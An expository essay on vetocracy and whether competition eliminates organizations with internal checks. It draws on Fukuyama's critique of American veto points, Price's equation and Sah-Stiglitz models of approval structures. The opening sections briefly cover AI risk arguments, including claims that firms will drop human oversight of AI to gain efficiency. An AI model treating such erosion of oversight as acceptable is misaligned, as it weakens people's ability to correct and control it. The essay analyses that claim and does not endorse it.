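# Vetocracy and competitive selection against pluralistic organizations

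## What internal checks are and how competition could select against them

In a pluralistic organization, several people or groups with different aims share power over the main decisions. Universities and hospitals are the standard examples. Jarzabkowski (2025), an encyclopedia entry, describes stakeholders who each hold legitimate power, so the organization must eventually deal with their interests. Coalition governments, federations and many companies also fit this description. In a single-minded organization, by contrast, all decisions serve one aim or one person's will. Most organizations fall between the two.

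Groups that share power usually do so through internal checks, which are rules or bodies inside an organization that can delay, change or stop a decision. At a company that wants to launch a child's car seat, for example, the finance department can delay the launch until the next quarter's budget, the legal department can make the marketers rewrite the claims on the box, and the safety team can stop the launch by refusing to sign. All three are internal checks, but only the safety team's signature is a veto point, a stage at which one person or body can stop a decision by refusing consent. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama coined the word vetocracy for a system with so many veto points that it cannot make necessary decisions.

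Checks and pluralism do not always go together. The car-seat company might belong to a founder who cares only about profit and keeps the safety team because recalls are expensive. It would then have a veto point but only one aim. The partners of a law firm may want different things and still settle everything by majority vote, with no vetoes. So evidence that checks put organizations at a disadvantage does not necessarily show that pluralism does.

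### Why the question comes up in debates about AI risk

One common argument for catastrophic risk from AI starts from a utility maximizer, a system that always picks the action that scores best on one fixed ranking of outcomes. Such a system has a reason to seize any resource that would help it, which puts it in conflict with everybody else. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that this argument "proves too much about corporations". Corporations can do things far beyond any individual, pursue goals and seek power, so most of the argument applies to them too. Yet people do not generally regard corporations as an existential threat, and nobody assumes that a corporation's goals are coherent. Grace calls things that push toward a goal without maximizing anything "pseudo-agents", and suggests that economic incentives may well favor them, much as employers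 often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who improvise for the good of the company.

Eric Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how institutions manage this. Planning teams propose alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operating units carry out bounded jobs, and monitors report problems. Institutions organized this way have sent spacecraft to the Moon without a unified agent controlling the whole. Drexler would organize powerful AI systems the same way, with competitors, critics and monitors in opposed roles, so that the parts restrain one another and no single part has to be trustworthy. But the teams behind a Moon landing check one another's work in the service of one goal. Their success shows that an organization can be capable without a single controlling mind, but it is weaker evidence that one can be capable when its parts have competing aims.

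However, competition may remove such institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that companies which keep strict human oversight would probably fall well behind those willing to cede control to AI systems, and will eventually be replaced by them. Dan Hendrycks describes a similar drift within a firm in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Human overseers check the AI's output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the firm drops the oversight to be more efficient. Both arguments are based on incentives rather than measurements, and both concern human oversight, which is only one kind of internal check. A company could hand all its purchasing to AI and still have a board, a union and a safety team with conflicting priorities.

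### Four claims inside the objection

Spelled out for pluralistic organizations in general, the objection needs four things to be true:

1. Internal checks slow decisions.
2. Slower organizations lose to faster ones.
3. Single-minded organizations take the losers' place, and not merely pluralistic organizations with better management.
4. AI enlarges the penalty for being slow.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, timing decisions with and without a sign-off could show that the sign-off slows them down, but not whether the delay hurts the company. The claims also all have to be true. If each has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24%.

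Whether slow decision-making is fatal depends on how much of the total time it takes up. Grace notes that working twice as fast is twice as good for only some tasks, and that thinking time is the bottleneck in only some of those. If crash tests and tooling for the car seat take a year, a two-week safety review adds about 4% to that time. AI could raise the penalty for slow decisions. If it cuts the rest of the work to four weeks, the same review adds 50%, unless AI speeds up the review as well.

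The claim about replacement is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a company with five sign-offs loses its market to a company with two. Checks have become rarer, but the winner is still a pluralistic organization. The objection holds only if a single-minded rival exists and beats the best-run pluralistic competitor, not just the average one. Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), which brought natural selection into the modern theory of the firm, points out that how common a type of organization becomes depends on both the probability that somebody tries it and the probability that it survives once tried.

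The claim about AI is important to the argument, though it comes last in the list. Pluralistic organizations are still common after centuries of competition, so either the competitive penalty has been small so far or something has offset it. Anyone who predicts that they will disappear has to explain what AI changes. The usual answer is a unified AI-driven actor, a firm or state in which AI systems that share one aim or serve one principal do most of the work.

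### Speed, quality and singleness of aim

Arguments on this subject often conflate distinct properties, such as decision speed and decision quality. Decision speed is the time from the first deliberate step on an issue to a commitment to act, whether or not that commitment is wise. Suppose the car-seat company earns $100,000 for every week a new model is on sale. Dropping a two-week safety review then earns it an extra $200,000 per launch. If a recall costs $20 million, the review saves money if it prevents more than one recall per hundred launches. Dropping the review makes the company faster, but whether it leads to better decisions depends on how many recalls the review would prevent.

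Having a single aim does not determine how fast an organization decides. A management team whose members have quite different priorities can be quick if everyone gets a hearing and the chief executive settles whatever they have not agreed on by Friday. An autocratic organization can be very slow because one person must approve everything. If a founder settles five matters a day while six arrive, the backlog will reach a hundred after a hundred working days, and a new request will then wait about twenty days for an answer. Delay also depends heavily on how an organization arranges its checks. Three departments that each have five days to review a proposal take up to five days if they work at the same time and up to fifteen if they work one after another.

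A study showing that fast companies do well therefore does not show that single-minded companies do well, unless there is separate evidence that the fast companies were the single-minded ones.

### What selection requires

Selection here means that some kinds of organization become more common because they survive, grow or attract imitators more than others do. It requires lasting differences between organizations, an effect of those differences on survival or growth, and some way for the successful version to persist or spread. These conditions come from biology, where they are usually called variation, selection and heredity. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, accepts them as sufficient for a limited kind of evolution, which is all the objection requires, but not for open-ended evolution.

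How strong the selection is matters as much as whether there is any. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, makes this point with Price's equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

change in the average of z = cov(v, z)

Here z is a characteristic, v is relative fitness (for a firm, its growth divided by the average growth), and cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two vary together. Suppose that firms with a safety veto supply half of an industry's output and grow 2% a year, while firms without one grow 6%. Let z be 1 for output from firms with the veto and 0 for the rest. The covariance is about −0.01, so the veto firms' share falls from 50% to 49% in the first year. If every firm keeps its rules, the share falls to a third after eighteen years.

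That result assumes that each firm keeps its rules, because the simple form of the equation holds only if the characteristic passes on intact. Suppose instead that each year one in twenty firms without a veto adopts one, and one in twenty firms with a veto drops it, because of a lawsuit, a merger or a new boss. The veto firms' share then settles a little above 40% with the same gap in growth rates, so a steady competitive penalty doesn't necessarily eliminate them.

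Yudkowsky thinks that real corporations retain very little from one generation to the next. They compete, die and occasionally spin off new firms, but much of a corporation's character comes from its top officers, who cannot be copied into the new firms. Bankruptcy weeds out incompetent firms, but this is a single round of selection and does not accumulate improvements over many generations, as selection on DNA does. In his view, nearly all of a company's complex structure therefore comes from human designers rather than selection.

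This argument should only partly reassure defenders of pluralism, because it is about complex features and deleting a sign-off is simple. One wave of bankruptcies or one management fashion could leave fewer firms with sign-offs. A large organization in which every part serves one aim is much harder to design, so the argument has more force there.

Other writers see more retention than Yudkowsky does. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) takes up an older idea from evolutionary economics, that a firm's routines store its knowledge and function like genes. AI might supply the fidelity that human firms lack. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible for an institution to preserve a detailed set of goals without loss and pursue it faithfully for a very long time.

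### Elimination, imitation and reform

Under elimination, firms that have a certain check close down, and the surviving firms don't change. Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. Soon the only travelers still moving are the ones on that road, even though none of them learned which road to take. Firms have to make a profit against their actual competitors, not perfect ones, so a slow company can last as long as its rivals are no better.

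A company can also survive through luck rather than fitness. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to match coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. The long success of one company run by a domineering founder or by committees is therefore weak evidence for running companies that way until one knows how many such companies started out.

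Imitation can change how firms are organized without any of them failing, and it can do so much faster than bankruptcy. Alchian calls it the economic counterpart of heredity. Firms identify what visible successes seem to have in common and copy it, but they can easily copy the wrong thing. Managers who admire a company with a brilliant product and an overbearing boss may find the boss's management style easier to copy than the product.

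In deliberate reform, an organization's members change a rule because they think it is bad, whether or not a rival has done better without it. The car-seat company might keep its safety team's veto but require the team to object within ten days. Reform matters a great deal to the objection because it lets a slow pluralistic organization become faster without becoming single-minded.

Checks can also weaken without a rival and without anyone deciding to remove them. In its closing remarks, *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) conjectures that organizations will prefer to hand AI the decisions that cause the most internal conflict, such as how to trade safety against speed, because the system's built-in limits turn a negotiation into a technical output. The organization would spend less time and fewer resources getting its parts to act consistently, but in time it may lose the ability to settle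 such conflicts itself.

Law can also protect internal checks from competition. If a country requires every maker of car seats to have an independent safety sign-off, the makers no longer differ in whether they have one, so the covariance in Price's equation is zero and competition among them cannot select against the sign-off. Makers in countries without such a law still differ from them, so competition through international trade can still select against it.

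Historical cases usually mix these processes. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, asks why sovereign territorial states displaced the city-states of Italy and the Hansa, a league of northern European trading towns, between about 1300 and 1650. The cities were not weak at first. In the mid-fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland territories had 60% more revenue than France. No single military defeat ended the Hansa. Territorial states encroached on its towns, but some towns also left the league for the protection of a prince, and German princes copied the administration of the territorial states. Kings also preferred to deal with other rulers who could bind their own subjects, which the league could not reliably do.

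Spruyt's history gives the objection some support, since the Hansa, a loose confederation, lost out to more hierarchical rivals. But the weakness Spruyt stresses is that the Hansa couldn't stop its members from free riding or hold them to agreements, and a league could have that problem however quickly it made decisions. Representative assemblies also had a large share of power in two of the winners, England and the Dutch Republic, which Spruyt counts among the states that held their own against larger empires.

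## Fukuyama's case against American checks and balances

The best-known modern argument that checks can cripple an organization is Francis Fukuyama's criticism of the US government. He made it in a 2013 essay for The American Interest and developed it in *America in decay*, which Foreign Affairs published in 2014. Fukuyama defends liberal democracy. He compares the US government unfavorably with those of Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Scandinavia, among others. Voters there can also remove their leaders, but fewer people can block what those leaders do in office.

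### Courts, lobbies and polarized parties

Fukuyama starts by observing that American courts and legislatures do work that civil servants do in other democracies. In the 1960s and 1970s Congress passed more than two dozen major civil rights and environmental laws. It did not want to leave enforcement to the agencies, so it gave more and more people the right to sue. Private enforcement suits rose from fewer than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. Fukuyama grants that litigation gave power to people whom politicians had shut out. Segregationists controlled the southern state governments, so the campaign against segregated schools had to go through the Supreme Court. But he objects to lawsuits as a routine way of governing, because they are slow and expensive and nobody can vote out the judges.

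Interest groups have also gained influence. The number of registered lobbying firms rose from 175 in 1971 to about 2,500 a decade later. These groups donate to politicians' campaigns and wait for unspecified favors, but rarely bribe anyone. Fukuyama draws here on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that stable democracies accumulate groups that live off the rest of the economy. This is the weakest part of the case. Some political scientists find that lobbying has no measurable effect on policy, and Fukuyama replies that this is implausible given how much lobbyists spend. He adds that lobbyists mostly distort the details of existing laws, out of public view. He may be right, but this makes the claim hard to test.

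The third cause is polarization. The Constitution has always contained many veto points, including a separately elected president, two chambers of Congress, strong courts and states with their own powers. While one party dominated, these checks made it pay attention to minorities. Now that two evenly matched parties agree on little, each uses the checks it holds to block the other. In Britain, the government presents a budget and the House of Commons accepts or rejects it in a single vote, usually within a week or two. An American budget spends months in committees, and its sponsors must strike deals with individual members to pass it.

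Each of the three problems makes the others worse. A group that loses in Congress can continue the fight in court, as opponents of the 2010 health care law did. Committees that answer to different groups give agencies contradictory instructions, so the agencies perform badly, and the public concludes that bureaucrats need tighter rules. The new rules leave officials less room for judgment, so the agencies perform even worse, and voters become reluctant to pay taxes to fund them.

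Fukuyama expected this to continue until an external shock like those that preceded earlier reforms: an assassination, a world war and the Great Depression. He argued that the people who could change the system benefit from it, since neither party wants to give up interest-group money, and that those who don't benefit are hard to organize. He also argued that Americans tend to respond to government failure with more participation and transparency, which well-organized activists are best placed to exploit. He thought a parliamentary system would solve many of the problems, but that the change was barely conceivable in a country that treats its Constitution as nearly sacred.

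He also calls vetocracy "only half the story", because Congress has already given some bodies, such as the Federal Reserve and the military, the power to act quickly with little supervision. When the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury made enormous decisions overnight.

### Who can stop a construction project

Fukuyama traced the mechanism through construction permits in *Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure* (2016). Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must publish an environmental impact statement before any action that would significantly affect the environment. If the effects are smaller, a shorter environmental assessment is enough. A large project in California can get stuck at six stages:

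| Stage | Who can intervene | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the lead agency | Federal agencies with overlapping duties | Argue over the choice for months |
| Writing the review | Every interested agency, often one after another | Force a rewrite or block the draft |
| Public consultation | Citizens and organized groups | Object on the record and demand documents |
| State and local review | State and city agencies | Require a second set of studies |
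| Lawsuits | Under California's own environmental act, anybody, anonymously and repeatedly | Delay the project or get a court to overturn an approval |
| Financing | Banks and bond issuers | Withhold money while a suit is pending |

Most of these people can delay the project but cannot refuse consent, so they do not hold a veto point in the strict sense. Only about 5% of suits under the California act overturn a project. But if no bank will lend until the suit ends, a plaintiff with a weak case has much of the power of a veto. Fear of lawsuits also makes agencies write much longer reviews. The review of a plan to raise the Bayonne Bridge, between Staten Island and New Jersey, took five years and produced 10,000 pages.

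Fukuyama illustrates these delays with the dredging of Oakland Harbor, a case he takes from the legal scholar Robert Kagan. In the 1970s the port planned to deepen the harbor for larger container ships. The Army Corps of Engineers, two federal wildlife and fisheries agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and their state counterparts all had to approve the plan. Opponents went to court against one plan after another for disposing of toxic material from the harbor floor, and each new plan brought more delay and higher costs. The Environmental Protection Agency became passive in response to the lawsuits. The final plan did not appear until 1994, and its cost was many times the original estimate. Rotterdam completed a comparable expansion in a fraction of the time.

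A project can be slow even when hardly anyone opposes it. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's book *Implementation*, which Fukuyama cites, follows a federal project of the late 1960s to create jobs by rebuilding Oakland's airport. Several dozen agencies wanted a say, and most of their approvals had to come one after another. At best, the approvals alone would have taken four and a half years. Since determined opponents can't explain this delay, the airport is better evidence than the harbor that checks themselves slow decisions.

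Fukuyama's comparison with Germany suggests that much depends on how a country arranges its checks. In Germany, a single authority typically reviews a project in about six months. Few people have standing to sue, and they must do so within a month, but the public takes part extensively during the design stage. Germany is a federation with a tradition of coalition government, so it got faster permits without giving up pluralism. Germany still has failures, such as Berlin's long-delayed airport. Britain has few constitutional veto points and still spent years debating a new runway at Heathrow.

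Fukuyama's history of the US Forest Service comes closer than these veto cases to an argument against pluralism itself. Gifford Pinchot built the agency in the early twentieth century around one job, the sustainable use of timber, and kept Congress out of its daily business. The agency later took on firefighting and then conservation without dropping any older mission. Timber buyers, homeowners and environmentalists each backed a different faction inside it, and its decisions often became gridlocked. Fukuyama blames the agency's decline on the loss of the autonomy that Pinchot had won.

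But the same history includes a disastrous mistake by the agency's experts. After a fire in 1910 killed at least 85 people, public outcry pushed the Forest Service toward suppressing wildfires. The foresters did not understand that many western forests need periodic fires. Dry undergrowth built up for decades and made the fires that did break out much larger. The agency officially reversed the policy only in the mid-1990s, after outside ecologists had attacked the goal of suppressing fires. An earlier and stronger outside check might have saved a lot of forest.

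### The 2025 debate about building

Two books brought this argument to a wider audience in 2025. In *Abundance*, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that progressives have written rules that block the housing and clean energy they say they want. Marc Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works* describes two traditions among American progressives, a Hamiltonian one that uses strong government to get things done and a Jeffersonian one that protects citizens from government power. In Dunkelman's account, the Jeffersonian tradition has dominated since the 1960s.

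In *An Abundance Reading List*, Fukuyama declared himself "one hundred percent onboard" with Klein and Thompson. His main climate example is transmission lines, which take nearly ten years to complete. Texas and Oklahoma produce a lot of wind power, partly because their permitting rules are lighter, but can't get it to the West Coast. His earlier *Vetocracy and Climate Adaptation* (2022) attributes the failure of recent environmental legislation to vetocracy.

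In *Our Hamiltonian Moment* (2025), Fukuyama calls the reaction against abuses like those of Robert Moses necessary, but thinks it went too far. He recalls that Moses, the official who rebuilt much of New York in the mid-twentieth century, bulldozed entire neighborhoods, that the residents had little recourse, and that most of the harm fell on poor black and brown communities. As an example of the reaction going too far, he says San Francisco held 50 town hall meetings over a single building project.

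Zachary Liscow (2024), a Yale law professor who studies construction costs, partly agrees. Liscow wants lighter permitting and procurement rules and would move some decisions to the federal level, but also blames a shortage of planners and managers, pay below private-sector levels, and poor data systems. An agency with too few engineers would build slowly even if Congress repealed half the procedures it must follow. Liscow also wants public participation to be faster and more representative, so in this view speed does not require excluding the public.

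Fukuyama's 2016 essay puts the cost of a full impact statement at no more than about $250,000, which is trivial next to the price of a bridge. The Niskanen Center's *The Law and Economics of Permitting* attributes the larger cost to design. Builders put a road on pylons or a line underground to give neighbors less to sue about. Part of the extra money is waste and part buys something the neighbors value, such as less noise or an unspoiled view, but construction cost per mile does not separate the two.

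Fukuyama's figures on who sues in California also need care. They come from a 2015 report by the law firm Holland & Knight, which has "litigation abuse" in its subtitle. It found that established environmental groups filed only 13% of the suits, and that government agencies trying to stop other parts of government filed 11%. These figures are good evidence that people use the law for purposes it wasn't meant to serve, but they don't show that the suits lacked merit. Challengers won nearly 43% of published appeals.

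### A president who overrides the checks

In *Checks and Balances* (2017), Fukuyama admitted that, despite his criticism of America's veto points, he was "happy enough" to have them once Donald Trump was in office. Courts were resisting the administration's immigration orders, and its major bills had stalled in Congress. But he also argued that persistent paralysis creates demand for a strongman and had helped elect Trump. In *Under Trump, You 'Petition The King'* (2025), an interview with Noema Magazine, he called the underlying problem "excessive proceduralism" and gave El Salvador as an example of where it can lead. President Bukele reduced crime there by jailing a large share of the country's young people outside the law.

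If that is right, a pluralistic government can turn into a single-minded one without losing to any rival, because its voters get tired of waiting. But Thomas Carothers, a specialist on democracy, has argued that poor government performance does not explain why democracies backslide. Fukuyama and two Stanford colleagues, Beatriz Magaloni and Chris Dann, replied in the Journal of Democracy that Carothers's method was faulty and that poor performance is one of the causes.

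Trump's second term raised the opposite worry, that the checks are too weak. In *Francis Fukuyama on 2025*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, Fukuyama described a president who tries to do everything by executive order, bypasses Congress and ignores the courts as far as he can. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw clear signs of "executive aggrandizement", in which an elected leader gradually centralizes power and undercuts the checks on it. Crooked Timber's *No (Despotic) Kings, but maybe Constitutional Monarchy?* (2025) attributes the problem to a design flaw in the American presidency, which combines too many functions in one person.

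The same system can have too many vetoes over bridges and too few over a president, largely because checks work only as long as the people in the system agree to abide by them, as Fukuyama's 2017 essay argues. Someone who hates the apartment block planned next door has every reason to sue, while a member of Congress who belongs to the president's party and fears the president's supporters has much less reason to resist. It is therefore hard to tell from the number of veto points which decisions anyone will actually stop.

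Fukuyama's diagnosis has changed little since 2013, but his remedy has become more specific. In 2013 and 2014 he blamed the constitutional structure, the courts and lobbies, and wrote with some envy of parliamentary systems. In *Why doesn't government work in the US?* (2025) he wants Congress and the states to cut back the procedures that have accumulated under the Constitution, but to keep the checks in the Constitution itself, which he calls "more important than ever". *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done* (2026) again calls for removing some veto points, and adds that the officials who receive more authority need new ways of answering to the public.

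Fukuyama went into more detail on a 2026 conference panel, which The UnPopulist published as *Authoritarianism with American Characteristics*. He said that some of the powers Trump had consolidated needed consolidating, because it had been extremely hard to remove a bureaucrat who performed badly. He said the next administration should decide which of them to keep instead of restoring the old arrangement. But he also wants a separation of powers within the executive branch to protect expertise. So he would give officials more authority to build things while reducing the president's power over those officials.

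Fukuyama's remedy would be hard to enact. The Institute for Progress's *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* names five sources of vetocracy: the two chambers of Congress, the Senate filibuster, the separately elected president, federalism and adversarial legalism. These can stop a permitting reform before it reaches the agencies. Fukuyama would cut procedures but leave most of these sources in place, so a bill to cut the procedures would still have to get past them.

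### What the cases leave out

Fukuyama's cases show how a required sign-off can cause delay, but they are much less useful for judging how often this happens, because routine permits rarely get written about. According to his 2016 essay, federal agencies produced about 350 full impact statements a year, which typically took six years each, and about 50,000 short assessments, which took nine to eighteen months. Full statements were therefore less than 1% of reviews. Opponents filed fewer than 175 federal suits a year under the act, a small number compared with 50,000 reviews. However, if most of those suits targeted full statements, they could have challenged nearly half of the largest projects.

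Bad decisions that somebody stopped are even harder to count. A highway that was never built through a neighborhood has no opening date or cost overrun, so it doesn't appear in any table of delays. The best indication of the value of stopping such decisions is what happened when nobody could object. Moses's expressways are one example, and the Niskanen Center mentions the highways of the 1950s, which went through neighborhoods with little consultation. Fukuyama gave another example at the 2026 panel. He said that Trump joined Israel's attack on Iran expecting a quick victory, and that nobody in the president's circle brought up the Strait of Hormuz. He pointed out that procedure exists to get good information to the person deciding as well as to prevent dictatorship. Harold Koh (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Executive*, argues more broadly that weak checks on presidents have made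 American democracy more prone to endless wars.

Dispersed authority also makes power harder to seize, a benefit that a study counting only delayed construction projects would miss. At the same panel, the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller said that highly centralized countries are easier for autocrats to take over, and gave Hungary as an example. Fukuyama agreed that the decentralized running of American elections makes them hard to manipulate. ECPS's *Professor Galston*, an interview with the political scientist William Galston, similarly credits federalism with slowing the concentration of national power.

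Since Fukuyama published his argument in 2013, output per person has grown considerably faster in the United States than in Britain, Germany, France or Japan, which have fewer vetoes. One would expect the opposite if vetoes were a serious handicap in competition between countries, so a slow government is not enough reason to conclude that a country will lose. The growth doesn't show that vetoes are harmless, because the United States also has the world's largest technology companies, cheap energy and a huge domestic market, and it might have grown faster still with better permitting. Nor does it refute Fukuyama, who wrote that same year that decaying institutions need not mean a declining country.

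Competition seems to operate within the United States, though so far it has mostly led to reform. Developers have built wind farms in Texas and Oklahoma, where permits are easier to get, although the wind is also better there. Texas still has a pluralistic government, with elections, courts and a legislature. When Sacramento was in danger of losing its basketball team, the Kings, to Seattle, California loosened its environmental review law for the new arena. In 2022, the legislature changed the same law within weeks after a court used it to limit enrollment at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025, it exempted much new housing in existing urban areas from the law.

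None of these reforms needed the systemic crisis that Fukuyama expected, but none changed the constitutional structure either. In 2023, Congress also set deadlines of two years for a full environmental impact statement and one year for a short assessment. The deadlines were part of a deal to raise the federal debt ceiling. Ten years earlier, Fukuyama had used a fight over that ceiling as one of his leading examples of vetocracy.

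## Formal models of what extra approvals cost and prevent

Case histories like Fukuyama's record the projects that checks delayed, but seldom the bad projects they stopped. A formal model can compare the two effects if it includes numbers for how often people misjudge projects. The best-known such model is in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), by the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz.

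### How individual mistakes add up

An organization receives a stream of proposed projects, some good and some bad, and its evaluators approve or reject each one. Evaluators make mistakes, but each is more likely to approve a good project (probability p₁) than a bad one (probability p₂). All the evaluators want the same thing, their mistakes are independent, and they tell each other only yes or no.

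Sah and Stiglitz model two ways for two evaluators to decide on a project. In a hierarchy, both must approve it, so each has a veto. In a polyarchy, either can approve it alone, and a project that one rejects goes to the other. The names can be misleading, because the hierarchy is the organization with internal checks, and a boss who decides everything alone fits neither model. The polyarchy resembles a market in which an inventor turned away by one firm can try another.

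If two evaluators each independently approve a certain kind of project with probability p, a hierarchy, which needs both approvals, accepts it with probability p². A polyarchy rejects it only if both evaluators do, so it accepts the project with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p). Since p is between 0 and 1, p² is smaller than p, and p(2 − p) is larger. An extra veto therefore blocks more good projects as well as more bad ones.

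Suppose that each evaluator at the car-seat company passes 80% of good designs and 30% of bad ones, and that half of all designs are good. A good design earns 1 (in millions of dollars, say). A bad one loses 1 or, if it leads to a recall, 3. With two required approvals and a loss of 1, the expected value per design is 0.5 × 0.64 − 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.275. The other values follow in the same way:

| Who must approve | Good designs passed | Bad designs passed | Value if a bad design loses 1 | Value if it loses 3 |
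|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 80% | 30% | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 96% | 51% | 0.225 | −0.285 |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 64% | 9% | 0.275 | 0.185 |
| Any two of three | 90% | 22% | 0.34 | 0.124 |
| All three | 51% | 3% | 0.243 | 0.216 |
| All ten | 11% | almost none | 0.054 | 0.054 |

If a bad design loses as much as a good one earns, the hierarchy does slightly better than one decider. If a bad design loses three times as much, one decider loses money on average, while the hierarchy still makes a profit.

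A single decider's performance is always exactly halfway between the hierarchy's and the polyarchy's, because p is the average of p² and p(2 − p). So if a second opinion is free, one of the two structures nearly always beats deciding alone.

Sah and Stiglitz point out in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) that whether to use a second evaluator as a veto or as a second chance depends on the projects the evaluators disagree about. In the example, they disagree about 32% of good designs and 42% of bad ones. A design they disagree about is therefore probably bad, and the company should reject it. Stricter evaluators, who pass 60% of good designs and 20% of bad ones, would disagree about 48% of the good and 32% of the bad, so the company should let either of them approve a design. When half the projects are good and the stakes are equal, a polyarchy, in which either evaluator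 can approve a project, does better if p₁ + p₂ is less than 1, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of good and bad projects that each evaluator passes.

Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favor polyarchy were the more plausible ones. Evaluators who know that most ideas are bad demand strong evidence before they approve anything, so they reject many good projects. Giving rejected projects a second chance is then worth more than checking approved projects again, even though a hierarchy is better at stopping bad ideas. When Sah and Stiglitz let the evaluators choose their own standards, the polyarchy earned more whenever fewer than half the projects were good. They showed this only for equal gains and losses and one simple pattern of errors, so it may not hold for a company that could lose more from a recall than it gains from a good product.

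The structure also affects what people propose. When evaluators are as lenient as in the example, a hierarchy attracts better proposals, because a good design is seven times as likely to pass as a bad one, compared with less than twice as likely in a polyarchy. When evaluators are strict, a polyarchy can attract better proposals, as long as inventors earn something even from ideas that nobody accepts.

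### How many vetoes are too many

The last row of the table describes a small vetocracy. The company launches only about one good design in nine, even though each evaluator passes four out of five and none is lazy, corrupt or opposed to good designs. With these error rates, the best number of required approvals is two if a bad design loses 1, and only three if it loses 3.

A company can also consult more people without giving each of them a veto. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) study committees that accept a project once enough members approve it. If members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, and projects would break even on average without screening, a simple majority is best. If projects are worse on average, a larger majority is best. As a committee grows, the best number of approvals grows by less than one for each new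 member. An organization that gives every new department a veto will therefore end up too strict.

Checks inside firms do less harm to the economy as a whole, because another firm can take up a rejected idea. If two companies each require two approvals, at least one of them accepts 87% of good designs and only 17% of bad ones. But the company that rejected the idea can still lose from it. Suppose it loses 0.5 whenever it rejects a good design, because a rival launches something similar. One decider is then worth 0.20 and the two-approval hierarchy 0.185, so the hierarchy loses its lead even though it judges designs as accurately as before.

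New kinds of products are especially vulnerable to vetoes. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, recalls that almost every major office-equipment company failed to see a market for copying machines, with Xerox the exception. Evaluators have few past cases to compare such a product with and find it hard to explain their judgment to each other. Sah suspects they very often reject very good projects of this kind. If the technical, marketing and finance departments can each veto an unfamiliar product, it may have almost no chance of approval.

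### What delay does to the comparison

These figures leave out the effect of delay. If a bad design loses 1, a delay that reduces the hierarchy's value by more than about 9% removes its advantage over one decider. If a car seat sells for two years and each week of delay loses a week of sales, the second approval is worthwhile only if it takes less than about nine weeks. For a product that sells for ten weeks, the limit is less than a week. If a bad design loses 3, this threshold doesn't apply, because one decider loses money and would do better to launch nothing.

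Sah notes that more time can make a decision more accurate, but circumstances change and rivals act in the meantime. Coordination nearly always adds delay, which probably does more harm when the economy is changing quickly.

Sah and Stiglitz find that delay does the least harm in a committee whose members all review a project at once, but this arrangement requires more work. In the example, the committee needs two reviews for every design, while the hierarchy averages 1.55 because its second evaluator never sees the designs the first one rejects. If each review took less work, with or without AI, it would be easier to keep a veto without the wait.

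The second approval is also worth less if the evaluators influence each other. If the second evaluator copies the first one's decision half the time, the hierarchy's advantage over a single decider falls by half, and a delay that reduces the hierarchy's value by about 5% erases what remains. Sah cites evidence that people who discuss data tend to shift their own interpretations toward the group's, even when they gain nothing by conforming. A safety team that hears the chief executive praise a design before the review may delay the design by two weeks while adding very little protection.

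*Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) models a committee that can keep gathering information before it votes. In the model, more diverse preferences and voting rules closer to unanimity both lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Yet members of a balanced committee would all rather let a moderate chairman decide how long to deliberate than be bound by a rule such as unanimity. This suggests that an organization can keep its different aims and still let one person decide when to stop deliberating.

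### Waiting for the other side to pay

Sah and Stiglitz assume that a rejected project is worth zero, which leaves out cases where rejection does harm, as it did in France after the First World War. The French parties agreed that the budget deficit had to end, but the right wanted more taxes on consumption, which fell mostly on the poor, and the left wanted a levy on wealth. In the fall of 1922, Conservatives and Socialists both opposed a plan to raise the income tax by 20% across the board. During the next eighteen months of inaction, inflation rose sharply, money left the country and speculators attacked the franc.

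In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) explain such delays with the war of attrition, a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize. Fighting hurts both animals, and the first to give up loses the prize. In the economic version, two groups face a growing public debt, and the inflation that helps cover the deficit harms them both. A reform would end the harm, but the group that gives in pays more than half of the new taxes. Each group knows how much the delay hurts its own side but can only guess how much it hurts the other. It holds out until the harm from waiting a little longer equals the gain from winning times the chance that the other group gives in during that time.

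Suppose two divisions of a company share a plant that loses money, and closing it will cost $10 million. The division that gives in first will pay $7 million and the other $3 million, so outlasting the other saves a division $4 million. If each month of waiting costs a division $200,000, it should hold out as long as it thinks the other has more than a 5% chance of giving in that month. If the division that gives in has to pay $9 million, outlasting the other saves $8 million, and the chance only has to exceed 2.5%. If they are certain to split the bill equally, neither has any reason to wait.

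The delay is strategic because neither division knows how long the other can bear to wait. Another study of the plant would not shorten the delay, since both already know that the plant should close. If both knew that waiting hurt one of them more, that one would give in at once. Instead, they learn this gradually, as each month without a concession makes it less likely that the other side is desperate.

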